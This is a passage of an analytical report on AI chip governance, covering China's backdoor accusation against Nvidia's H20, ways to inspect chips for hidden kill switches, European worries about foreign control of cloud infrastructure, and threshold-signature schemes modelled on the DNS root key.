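All three are technically possible. The article's simplest example is a chip that shuts down after 500 hours of use, or about three weeks of continuous running. Chinese companies had been buying H20s since late 2023, but the article mentions no H20 that had shut down this way. A timer set for several years, or one that waited for a special signal, would be consistent with the chips' behaviour so far.

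A usage licence would be the hardest kind of kill switch to hide, because the chip would stop working without regular renewal. A buyer who disconnected an H20 from the internet would soon notice if it stopped. A shutdown command would be easier to conceal, but an operator can block it. A secret kill switch would therefore probably need to be either a timer or a trigger hidden in something the operator willingly loads, such as a software update.

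The article named its main American source, the 2024 CNAS report that proposed operating licences for AI chips. It accurately described how a manufacturer could disable a chip by declining to renew its licence, but was less careful about how much of the design already existed. CNAS wrote that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia sold chips with many of the necessary features, such as secure boot, but that current AI chips had only some parts of the design. Yuyuan Tantian turned this into a claim that Nvidia's AI chips had most of the functions, some of them not yet activated. It also left out the report's argument that chip governance does not need secret monitoring or backdoors.

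CNAS had given Chinese readers some reason to worry about chips already being made by suggesting that, in the short term, firmware updates could add an early form of operating licence to exported AI chips. It also proposed rewarding companies that built in security features with easier access to foreign markets, including lower-risk customers in China. Yuyuan Tantian linked this proposal to the American decision to let the H20 back into China and implied that Nvidia might have accepted such a bargain. But the decision had a public explanation. Asia Times describes it as part of an exchange after talks in London in June, in which China resumed exports of rare earths and the United States agreed to allow H20 shipments, among other things.

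These proposals are also unlikely to have shaped the original H20, which went on sale before CNAS published its report in January 2024 and well before the Chip Security Act reached Congress. A secret American programme could have existed without a public proposal, but in that case the proposals are not evidence of it.

American supporters of chip controls had an incentive to stress that the technology was nearly ready, because Congress is unlikely to require something that nobody can build. Bill Foster said in May 2025 that "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI technology out of the wrong hands. In Washington this was an argument that Nvidia could add the features, but in Beijing it could be taken as an admission that Nvidia already had them. The CAC's word "mature" obscured this difference, and the White House plan obscured it further by referring to "existing" location features.

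The CAC was closer to the truth about tracking than about remote shutdown. Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced later in 2025, showed that the company could build location software. But operators install that software themselves, so it is not evidence that the H20 had a hidden tracker.

### Why a denial could not settle the matter

Nvidia's denial is weak evidence that the H20 has no backdoor, because the company would deny having one either way. The denial still deserves a little weight, since a company caught lying about this would face lawsuits and could lose most of its foreign customers. The AI expert Guo Tao described Nvidia's predicament as one of "proving innocence", according to Chinascope's *China Questions NVIDIA H20 Chip Security as Trust Deficit Emerges* (2025). He argued that outsiders cannot see into a closed chip design and that a company's promise cannot satisfy a national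 security review.

Nvidia's denial could also be sincere but wrong. Asia Times cites a Chinese commentator who claims, drawing on remarks by Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, that someone could insert malicious code while a chip is being made, packaged or tested. Nvidia leaves much of that work to other companies, so its executives might not know if this happened.

Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, reports that people close to the CAC worried that the United States might one day threaten China by disabling Nvidia's chips remotely. Because Nvidia signs the H20's firmware, it could later offer operators a harmful update, even if the chip had no backdoor when it left the factory. This fear is more reasonable than the one in the CAC's notice, and Nvidia's denials in August did not address it.

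### What tests on a finished chip could show

Chinese experts wanted Nvidia's denial to be verified. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, called for technical audits, code reviews or third-party checks. MLex's *Chinese experts flag data theft, AI security risks* (2025) reports a similar call for stronger reviews to find backdoors and firmware flaws in imported chips.

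The easiest test is to run the chip on an isolated network and record everything it tries to send. This could show whether the chip reports its location or stops working when it cannot reach a server, but it would be unlikely to find a hidden trigger. If the trigger were a secret 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion values a second would need almost 600 years to try them all, and a designer could easily use a longer number.

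Source review, in which inspectors read the firmware's original code, could reveal an undocumented command or a location check. The inspectors would also have to confirm that the H20 runs that code and no other, for example by building the firmware themselves and comparing the result with the version on the chip. They might still miss a backdoor that looks like an ordinary programming error. Nvidia would also have to reveal valuable secrets to a government that supports its Chinese competitors, unless both sides could agree on an independent reviewer. Each new firmware release would need another review.

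Neither method would reliably find an extra circuit. To find one, inspectors would have to remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph each under an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design files. The circuit could be tiny. The licence-checking circuit in Petrie's off-switch would use about one in every two million of an AI chip's transistors, and a simple timer would need far fewer.

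Computers can do much of the comparison. In 2022, researchers in Bochum, Germany, compared four chips with design files that their colleagues had secretly altered, and found 37 of the 40 changes. But those chips had much larger circuits than the H20's, and the researchers had the design files. If Nvidia itself had added a backdoor, it might be in the design files too. Inspectors would then have to work out what every circuit does, which is a far bigger job than spotting differences.

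Taking a chip apart also destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a backdoor were part of the H20's basic design, every chip would have it, so examining one would be enough. If someone had altered one chip in a hundred during packaging, inspectors who took apart 100 chips would have about a 37 per cent chance of finding no altered chips (0.99¹⁰⁰). However, shutting down most of a country's AI computing would require a backdoor in most of the chips, and sampling works well in that case.

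Together these tests could make a backdoor much less likely, but they could not prove that none exists. A confirmed discovery would prove that the H20 has one. The CAC published no such discovery with its accusation, which is modest evidence in Nvidia's favour because a working demonstration would have embarrassed both Nvidia and the US government. But an intelligence service might have preferred to keep the discovery secret and study it.

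Suspicion of a backdoor can last a long time when nobody can check the explanation. The National Security Agency supplied "seed" numbers for an elliptic-curve standard adopted in 2000 without saying where they came from, and some cryptographers suspected that it had chosen them to create a backdoor. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its AI models had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. A backdoor became much less plausible because others could repeat the calculation. Nvidia has no similarly short calculation that would account for everything in an H20.

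### What China bought afterwards

By 12 August 2025, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the guidance was strongest for government and national security work by state or private companies. Chen had expected H20 sales to stay strong, but they were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

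The debate then turned to the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. Trump agreed to allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the United States began to consider applications case by case. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes the debate in China over whether to buy. Supporters wanted the best available chips to speed up Chinese AI. Opponents pointed to the H20 as proof that the United States could grant access and then suddenly withdraw it. Their argument did not depend on a backdoor, since Washington had cut off the H20 in April 2025 by refusing to let Nvidia sell any more. A kill switch would go further than an export ban, because it would also disable chips the buyer already has.

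Beijing restricted imports of the H200 even after Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August 2026 under case-by-case Chinese import licences. Each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

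By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (Reuters reports, cited in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Asked about the chips in Hong Kong, a foreign ministry spokesman called China's position "consistent" and referred the question to other authorities (孟, *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应*, 2026).

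Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China under American licences in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason.

### Security, bargaining or help for Chinese chips

In August 2025, Chen read the accusation mainly as a political move. The CAC summoned Nvidia just after trade talks in Stockholm but let sales continue, which Chen thought let Beijing look strong at home and remind Washington that it could walk away from a deal. The timing fits this reading, particularly as Chinese companies had already been buying the H20 for well over a year. But Beijing later restricted the H200 too, which is harder to explain this way. If the accusation had been mainly a bargaining move, Beijing should have relaxed once Washington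 offered that better chip.

Support for domestic chips explains those restrictions better. Yuyuan Tantian's article also made complaints unrelated to backdoors. It said the H20 had only about 20 per cent of the H100's computing power, and that its energy efficiency, at 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, fell short of a Chinese standard of 0.5. Commentators quoted by Asia Times worried that demand for the H20 would take sales from Huawei's Ascend chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had argued that the American plan to keep China dependent on US technology conflicted with Beijing's drive for self-reliance, and the limits on the H200 support that argument.

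Still, the security concern was probably partly genuine. The strictest guidance on the H20 covered government and security work, where a backdoor would do the most harm. If China had only wanted to help its own chipmakers, it would have had more reason to target the big internet companies, which buy far more chips. But a government convinced that Nvidia's chips were copying data or could be shut down remotely would be unlikely to have let ByteDance and Tencent install thousands of H200s. This suggests that officials thought a kill switch was possible but had no proof of one, and wanted to limit the damage if the United States ever used it. Buying Chinese chips served that purpose and also helped Huawei, so the security and industrial motives are hard to separate.

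The episode suggests that proposing a control can reduce American chip sales before anyone builds it. CSIS warned that confidence in American products could weaken if buyers believed they had intrusive features. The H20 gave Beijing an opportunity to encourage that belief, but China also wants its own chips, so nobody can say how many sales Nvidia lost because of the backdoor accusation.

### China and mandatory Fleet Intelligence

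On 17 November 2026 China's commerce ministry condemned a new US rule limiting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries, and threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). On 4 December Jawa Pos' *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respons Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan* (2026) reported that the Chinese government had responded to Huang's Senate testimony by objecting to treating technology as a security issue. The CAC had itself treated technology as a security issue when it summoned Nvidia.

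Neither statement was a response to Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, and Beijing does not seem to have commented on that decision in the first few days after it. Chinese technology reporters were calm about it. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), an article on the news site ifeng (凤凰网), said the tool was neither a GPS locator built into the chip nor a remote shutdown system, and that Nvidia had not given a start date or explained whether the rule covered older equipment.

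The tool could still affect Chinese companies. Many of the H200s they may buy have to stay abroad, and they also rent computing power in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where neoclouds will have to install the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists both countries among those where the new limits on remote use apply. By keeping American chips out of mainland China, Beijing reduces what a foreign kill switch could shut down at home, but also leaves more of its companies' computing where Nvidia and American auditors can monitor it.

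## Foreign legal control over cloud infrastructure

European governments also worry about depending on American technology, although the United States is their ally. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to the chair of a French parliamentary inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). An American company or agency that held a governance key would have to obey American law, so a lawful order could make it use the key against chips in another country. This objection does not depend on a hidden backdoor like the one China summoned Nvidia about, which nobody has shown to exist.

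### From an order in Washington to a chip in Frankfurt

Suppose an American body signs the usage licences for a data centre in Frankfurt. The US government could order it to:

- refuse licences to certain chips. Each licence in Petrie's design names one chip, so the order could single out a ministry or a laboratory and leave the rest of Germany alone
- reveal its records of where chips are and who runs them, or hand over the private key itself
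- disable chips at once, if they accept signed cancellations or firmware from the key holder.

The operator could sue in Germany and win, but a German court cannot sign a licence. At most, it could fine the key holder's German branch, if there is one, and the holder would then have to choose which country's law to break. The operator could also sue in an American court, but that court would apply American law and would probably defer to the government on sanctions and national security.

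Vincent Strubel, who heads the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told the inquiry under oath in April 2026 that this lack of any remedy was the central problem. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026), he argued that France should consider what leverage a foreign state holds, whatever its intentions, because major technology choices last 20 or 30 years and nobody can promise that today's alliances will last as long.

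Strubel distinguished between a foreign government reading data and stopping a service. For the first risk, he named the US CLOUD Act, which can oblige an American company to hand over data it controls even if it stores the data abroad. He also named FISA, an American surveillance law, and China's intelligence law. A foreign government can stop a service by other means, such as export controls, a risk Strubel called a kill switch.

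A licence key would give a government mainly the power to stop a service, while a firmware key would give it both powers.

The European Union makes similar demands of cloud companies. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, reminded the inquiry that a 2023 EU regulation lets authorities in one member state order a provider to produce electronic evidence wherever it is stored. An American operator that needed licences from a key holder in Brussels would have the same complaint as the operator in Frankfurt.

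### The prosecutor's e-mail account

On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. That May, the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft did not respond to Quell's request for comment.

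Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later gave a different account, saying that the company's actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to ...", as Justice Info's *Life under sanctions* reports. Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services".

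In both versions, Khan lost his Microsoft account after the sanctions, and neither rules out that the rest of the court kept its e-mail. They differ on who made the decision. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, told a committee of British MPs that the court, "not Microsoft", had decided to end Khan's service. The company later asked Parliament to correct his evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Even if the court did make the decision, it may have given up one account to protect the others.

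Techzine reports that the case fed European fears that Trump could use American technology companies as a kill switch. The term fits only loosely, because nobody has shown that the government told Microsoft to turn off a particular account. Sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to the people they name, so the companies themselves must find and cut off those services. A licence holder might have to treat a sanctioned laboratory in the same way. Replacing thousands of AI chips would be much harder for the laboratory than opening another e-mail account, which Khan could do the same day.

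The United States later sanctioned several of the court's judges, including Nicolas Guillou of France, who had authorised arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Guillou gave evidence to the French inquiry, and Theatrum Belli, a French defence website, calls the chapter on cutting off digital services the most striking part of the inquiry's report.

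### Microsoft's promise to go to court

Smith had tried to reassure European customers on 30 April 2025, two weeks before the Associated Press story. He said in Brussels that Microsoft "will go to court" if any government orders it to suspend or cease operations in its European data centres (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft said it would write the commitment into its contracts and put a board of European nationals in charge of its European data centres, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says it’ll protect EU cloud customers from shutdown demands*.

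Microsoft has promised to contest an order to suspend cloud operations in Europe, but not to disobey one. It might have to comply while the case went on unless a judge suspended the order. It is also unclear whether the promise covers an order to cut off one sanctioned customer. Microsoft says that losing Khan as a user did not interrupt its service to the court.

flyingpenguin's *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers*, a post on a security blog, objects that Smith's pledge does not mention orders to hand over data. De Bilbao partly answered this in May 2026, when she told the French inquiry that Microsoft was bound by contract to challenge those orders in court too. She added that it had never given a foreign authority the data of a French public-sector customer.

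Fortune reports that Microsoft also planned to store computer code in Switzerland, where European partners could access it and keep services running if the company lost in court. Stored code would not help with a governance key, because a chip waiting for a licence needs a signature and the code cannot produce one. The equivalent precaution would be to keep a spare private key outside American jurisdiction, with a matching public key that the chips already accept.

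### The EU's proposed cloud law

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to increase Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign providers. The proposal was still going through the legislative process on 18 November, when the European Parliament updated its briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported a similar push by lawmakers.

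The proposal would create four levels of assurance for cloud services and set rules for how public bodies assess risks and buy those services. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud in Sensitive Government* (2026) says that the CLOUD Act prevents American companies from meeting the standards. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, called the proposal discriminatory on the day it came out and warned that it would fragment the market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*).

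Irion and Warso, who want public money to support European open-source technology, expect the proposal to change much less. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), they argue that it will probably preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence on foreign companies as an information security issue. The critics could all be right if the strictest levels exclude American providers but few public contracts require them.

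Tests of who owns and runs a cloud could also miss a governance key held abroad. A European company could own the buildings, employ only Europeans and still depend on a foreign signature to keep its chips working. Strubel told the inquiry that the whole supply chain matters, and that protection from foreign law is all or nothing. He warned that a cloud could score well on a graded scale of sovereignty and remain fully exposed to foreign law, because that risk makes up only a small part of the score.

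### How an outside encryption key works

Cloud companies already let outsiders hold keys that their services depend on, and they advertise this as protection for customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers keep encryption keys in a system of their own, which it calls an external key manager. AWS's *External key stores* describes what happens when a customer saves a file:

1. The AWS storage service asks Amazon's key service for a data key, a fresh random key that will encrypt this file.
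2. The key service creates the data key and encrypts a copy of it with a key that Amazon holds.
3. It sends the encrypted copy to the customer's proxy, a program that stands between AWS and the external key manager, and signs the request so that the proxy knows where it came from.
4. The proxy checks the request. It can also apply the customer's own rules about who may use the key.
5. The external key manager encrypts the copy again, with the customer's key, and sends it back.
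6. Amazon's key service gives the storage service the twice-encrypted copy and the plain data key.
7. The storage service encrypts the file with the plain data key, destroys that key and stores the twice-encrypted copy beside the file.

To open the file later, AWS has to send the twice-encrypted copy of the data key back to the customer's system, because neither side can decrypt it alone. If the customer disconnects that system, AWS cannot recover the data key, although some services keep an unencrypted copy in memory for a short time.

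Google Cloud offers a similar service, External Key Manager, which works with its AI platform, Vertex AI. Customers can have Google attach a reason to every request, and they can refuse any request whose reason they do not accept. They can also pay a trusted local partner to run the external system for them.

Strubel does not think encryption solves the problem (step 6). The cloud company needs the unencrypted data key to work on the data, so at that moment it has access to both the key and the data and could have to hand the data over. Some hardware can hide data from the cloud company while the data is in use, but Strubel considers it too unreliable and too limited to replace trust in the provider. AWS representatives disagreed, telling the inquiry that the company's security hardware prevents its staff from reaching customers' data, and that it had never given the US government data belonging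 to companies or governments outside the United States.

An external key gives no protection against an order to stop the service, because AWS could switch off its servers no matter who held the key.

### The providers' own warnings

AWS says that for most customers the extra risk of delays and downtime will "exceed the perceived security benefits" of an external key. It guarantees that its standard key store will be available 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, but offers no such guarantee for external key stores. If the customer loses an external key, nobody can recover the data.

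Speed is a problem because a program has to wait while the outside key manager answers. AWS recommends a round trip of 35 milliseconds or less. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the key manager can be at most 3,500 kilometres away, and in practice it must be much closer. AWS requests time out after 250 milliseconds, according to HyTrust's *KeyControl Vault and AWS XKS (HYOK) Limitations*.

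Google Cloud's External Key Manager gives an outside key system only 150 milliseconds to respond. Google's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* calls the service an "explicit risk tradeoff" between reliability and control of data, and warns that reads and writes may fail when the outside system is down. It advises customers to run at least two copies of the system, with three machines in each, and to change one copy at a time. When many users share a system, it recommends dividing them into independent groups so that a fault in one group cannot spread to the others. A licence authority could likewise give each cloud company its own server, which would limit the damage from a mistaken refusal.

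Relying on a month-long usage licence renewed early is less demanding than relying on the keys that cloud companies already sell, because the chip can wait days for a reply.

### Why customers accept one key and may reject the other

Outside keys and governance keys give power to different people, so the popularity of outside keys with regulated customers, such as banks and public bodies, would be a poor argument for governance keys.

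| | External encryption key | Governance key for usage licences |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the holder | The customer | A law, an export condition or the chip's seller |
| Whose instructions the holder follows | The customer's | A regulator's or a government's |
| What a refusal stops | Access to data encrypted with that key | The chip and everything running on it |
| How soon it takes effect | At the next request, or when a stored copy expires | When the licence runs out |
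| How to leave | Encrypt the data again with an ordinary key | Replace the chips |

A customer that uses an external encryption key both benefits from the control and bears the risk that it fails. A bank that disconnects its key manager, for example, locks out itself as well as AWS, but it can choose not to use an external key for files where the risk isn't worth it. An operator whose chips need usage licences bears the risk mainly for other people's benefit and can't opt out.

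AWS and Google already offer services that work with keys they cannot use without permission, which disproves the broad claim that no cloud should depend on a key outside its operator's control. But they accept this for one customer's data at a time, at that customer's request, and a customer who regrets the choice can leave while the key still works.

### S3NS and the right to inspect an update

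France has adopted a stronger safeguard than encryption by having a French company run the American technology. S3NS, which the French defence and security group Thales created with Google, employs nearly 200 people and runs Google's cloud software in data centres it controls. Google's representative told the inquiry that Google has an observer's seat at S3NS but no vote or veto.

In December 2025 ANSSI awarded the S3NS service PREMI3NS its SecNumCloud qualification, which involves checking 1,200 points, including the provider's nationality, ownership and management. French operators of vital services must use qualified clouds for any critical system they put in a cloud. S3NS says its service is immune to non-European laws that apply outside their own countries. Strubel claimed only that the qualification gives the best protection now available. According to Futurum's *S3NS & Sovereignty*,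 S3NS also sells CRYPT3NS, which adds encryption controls to ordinary Google Cloud. Google still runs the servers for CRYPT3NS, so an order to Google could stop the service.

Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes how S3NS handles Google's updates. S3NS sends each update to a quarantine system that holds no customer data, where software takes it apart, checks it against a list of security criteria and compares its behaviour with that of the previous version. S3NS then decides whether to install it. About five million components go through this process each year. S3NS can also read the source code, though Strubel conceded that this does not reveal every flaw.

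Strubel said that Google could not switch the service off, because companies that supply technology to a qualified cloud do not help run it day to day and have no access to its data. But he did not claim that such clouds were independent. They would all quickly become less secure if updates stopped, and he thought Europe's position would soon be untenable if it lost updates altogether.

A usage licence would give a foreign organisation a role in daily operation, which this arrangement is designed to prevent. S3NS could reject a suspicious update and keep running the old version, but it could not keep running once a licence expired. AWS would face the same problem with the separate European cloud it opened in January 2026. Its representative said that cloud could operate even if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world, but if its chips needed licences from abroad, it could do so only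 until the licences ran out.

Thales is preparing a German version of this arrangement, which it expects to open to all customers by the end of 2026, according to Aviation & Defence Universe. Thales had also planned to add Vertex AI to the French service from the third quarter of the year, so who can stop the AI chips in these clouds is becoming a practical question.

### What a host country might accept

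French policy on 5G suggests how France would react if a foreign organisation controlled the licences for its AI chips. Strubel explained that France concluded it had to exclude some suppliers of 5G equipment because suppliers have to work directly on the network. A foreign organisation that must approve each chip every few days is more like those suppliers than like Google in S3NS. But France could buy 5G equipment from Ericsson and Nokia, which are European. It has no European substitute for Nvidia's best AI chips, so it might accept a licence on the right terms.

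One possible term is a seat for the host among several states that jointly control the key. The seat's value depends on the operation. If every firmware change needs the host's signature, the host can block a harmful one, much as S3NS can reject an update. But a veto does not help if the other holders refuse to renew licences, because the host cannot issue one with a single vote. A seat would preserve most of the control's purpose, but for the same reason it may not satisfy a country that fears being outvoted.

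The host country would be better protected if a local organisation held its own private key and the chips there accepted its licences without approval from abroad. That organisation would have to be beyond the foreign government's legal reach, so the European subsidiary of an American company would not qualify, even with a European board.

The control could then still catch smugglers and companies that broke the host's rules, if the host wanted to catch them. It could not restrain the host government, which could license any chip it liked. Washington might accept that in Germany, but not in a country whose officials tolerate the resale of chips to China.

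Local keys also give thieves more targets. If 30 countries each had a 1 per cent chance a year of having a key stolen, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰). The damage would be smaller if each key worked only on chips sold to the country that holds it. The factory could arrange this by building that country's public key into the chip before export, though this would make the chip hard to resell legally elsewhere.

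More flexibly, a central key holder could sign a certificate that makes chips accept the local key. But the central holder could cut off the host by not renewing a certificate that expires, and could not revoke a stolen key if the certificate never expires. With a one-year certificate, the host would at least have up to a year to dispute a shutdown before it took effect.

The host could instead have a right to override the check. The chips would normally run on foreign licences, but a national court or minister could use an emergency key to keep them running if the foreign holder refused to renew the licences or did not respond. With 30-day licences renewed halfway through, the host would have at least 15 days to decide before any running chip stopped. The emergency key could stay offline until it was needed, which would make it harder to steal than a local key that signs licences every day.

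With an override in place, the foreign government could not stop the host from using the chips, but it could still learn through attestation that they were running on the emergency key. It could then refuse to sell the host any more. That threat might be enough for export controls, since a country that wants the next generation of chips has a reason not to abuse its override. The threat would be a poor defence against a government willing to lose future chips to finish one dangerous training run on those it already had.

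## Splitting the key and limiting what it can do

One way to share control of a governance key is to give the host country a seat. Another is to divide the key among several organisations, so that no single thief, employee or government can use it. Designers can also limit what the key does, no matter who holds it, but most limits weaken enforcement.

### How several holders make one signature

A threshold signature needs at least *k* of *n* holders. The usual way to divide the private key is to hide it in a line or curve. If any two of three holders should be able to sign, a computer picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at height *d*, the private key, and gives each holder one point on it. A single point reveals nothing about *d*, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any height. Two points fix the line and therefore *d*. For a threshold of three,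 the computer picks a parabola, which takes three points to fix. For a threshold of *k*, it picks a curve with random coefficients:

*f(x) = d + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹*

Real schemes use remainders after division by a large prime number, so a share does not hint even at the key's rough size.

With a threshold signature, each holder uses its own share of the key to compute a piece of the signature, so the holders never have to rebuild the whole key on one machine, where an intruder could copy it. The pieces combine into an ordinary signature, which the chip checks against one public key without any extra circuitry. The holders can also create their shares jointly, so that no computer ever has the whole key. Threshold signing is harder with ECDSA, the method in Petrie's off-switch, but cryptographers have working protocols for it. A chip could instead require several separate signatures,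 which is simpler for the holders but takes up more space on the chip.

### Theft, absence and shared failures

Suppose signing takes three of five independent holders, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing its share to a thief. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, so the chance that exactly three lose their shares is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or about 0.0000098. Adding the much smaller chances for four and five gives a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 100,000 that enough shares are stolen to sign, compared with 1 in 100 if a single holder had the whole key.

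Requiring all five holders to sign makes theft harder still, but one absent holder then blocks every signature. If each is independently absent 1 per cent of the time, at least one is absent 4.9 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁵). When *k* of *n* holders must sign, any *n − k + 1* of them can block a licence, by accident or on purpose.

| Holders needed, out of five | Yearly chance that thieves get enough shares | Holders who can block a signature | Share of the time that absences block signing |
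|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 5 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 20 million |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 20 million | 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 4.9% |

A firmware key should have a high threshold, perhaps four of five, because a stolen key does more harm than a delayed release. For a licence key, operators mainly fear refusal, so they would prefer two of five. Four governments would then have to refuse to stop a fleet. But any two governments could license a barred developer's chips without the others' consent. Raising the threshold prevents this, but makes it easier for a few governments to block licences.

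A thief could steal one share, wait, and steal another in a later year, which the yearly figures don't account for. Over ten years each holder has a 9.6 per cent chance of losing its share, and the chance that at least three do rises to about 1 in 130. The holders can prevent this build-up by refreshing their shares every year. They jointly add a random curve that crosses the axis at zero, which moves everyone's point but leaves *d* unchanged. Shares stolen in earlier years become useless, and the ten-year risk falls to about 1 in 10,000. Because the public key stays the same, this works even for chips with the key wired into the silicon.

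These figures assume the holders are independent. If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance a year of a single event that exposes every share, the total risk is about 0.101 per cent, or 1 in 990. That is about a tenth of the risk with a single holder, but about a hundred times the risk with independent holders. Adding holders cannot bring it below 0.1 per cent. Such an event could come from a flaw in software they all use, a compromised security module from a common supplier, or one government with legal power over enough of them. A mathematical break in the signature method would bypass the holders altogether.

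Keeping the holders independent is especially hard for a licence key, because servers have to approve requests automatically. If the other holders signed whatever a central server had approved, a thief would need to fool only that server. Each holder would add protection only if it checked applicants against its own records.

### The root key of the internet's domain name system

The domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, has used a jointly controlled key since 2010. Computers called resolvers look up the addresses, and many check signatures to detect forged answers. The signatures lead back to one key pair, the root key. Its public half is stored in resolvers around the world, much as a regulator's public key would be stored in chips. ICANN, an American non-profit, controls the private half through an affiliate that runs the Internet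 Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside experts, called crypto officers, to activate the security module that holds the key. ICANN keeps modules at two sites, in California and Virginia, each with its own seven officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 14 officers, who come from 13 countries, including Chile, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe. Each officer has a physical key to a deposit box at the site that contains a smart card for the module. The policy publishes the PIN shared by every card, 11223344, so the security depends on the boxes, the safes and the witnesses.

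The officers unlock a module that contains the whole key, so the arrangement is not a threshold signature. Someone who could break into the module would not need the officers. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) explains that the design mainly guards against undetected access, because IANA could replace the key if it discovered a break-in. A regulator whose public key was wired into chips could not replace the key, so it would have more reason to use a true threshold signature.

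The DNS arrangement also gives other countries less protection than the list of officers suggests. Both sites and the encrypted backups of the key are in the United States. Seven more people, including one from China and two from the United States, hold shares of the key that decrypts the backups, and recovery requires five of them. But if an American court closed the buildings, they could not reach the backups.

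The officers usually meet four times a year, at ceremonies that IANA streams online. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* explains that each time they use the root key to sign working keys for the next three months. The American company Verisign uses those keys for everyday signing. A chip regulator could similarly keep a jointly held key offline and use it every three months to authorise a new key for its licence server. A thief who broke into the server would get a key that soon expired. However, the chips would need a reliable clock to enforce the expiry. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists one as a requirement for its design, but Petrie's off-switch has none.

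In February 2020 a safe at the California site would not open. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the ceremony took place four days late. The delay caused no outage, because the officers were signing keys for use from April to June.

The pandemic caused more trouble two months later. *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2020) reports that ICANN's board saw that risk if too few people could meet. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that the officers took part by video and only seven people entered the building. Davies adds that those seven were all staff of ICANN or its affiliate, and that four officers had sent their credentials to staff in Los Angeles. The operator's own staff therefore had enough credentials to activate the key, which the rule about outside officers normally prevents.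 They signed nine months of keys, so the next ceremony could wait until February 2021.

Davies calls spreading the roles around the world "basically your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat". Dispersal makes it difficult for the holders to collude, but it also makes them hard to bring together in an emergency. A governance scheme should specify in advance who may act for a missing holder. Otherwise, the operator or one government may make that decision under pressure.

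ICANN has changed the root key twice. It postponed the first change from October 2017 to October 2018 because of "confusing signals" in the root server system, according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018). It generated the key for the second change in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. Resolvers with automatic updates trust a new key after it has been visible to them for 30 days. By July 2026, more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that reported their status had adopted the new key, according to ICANN.

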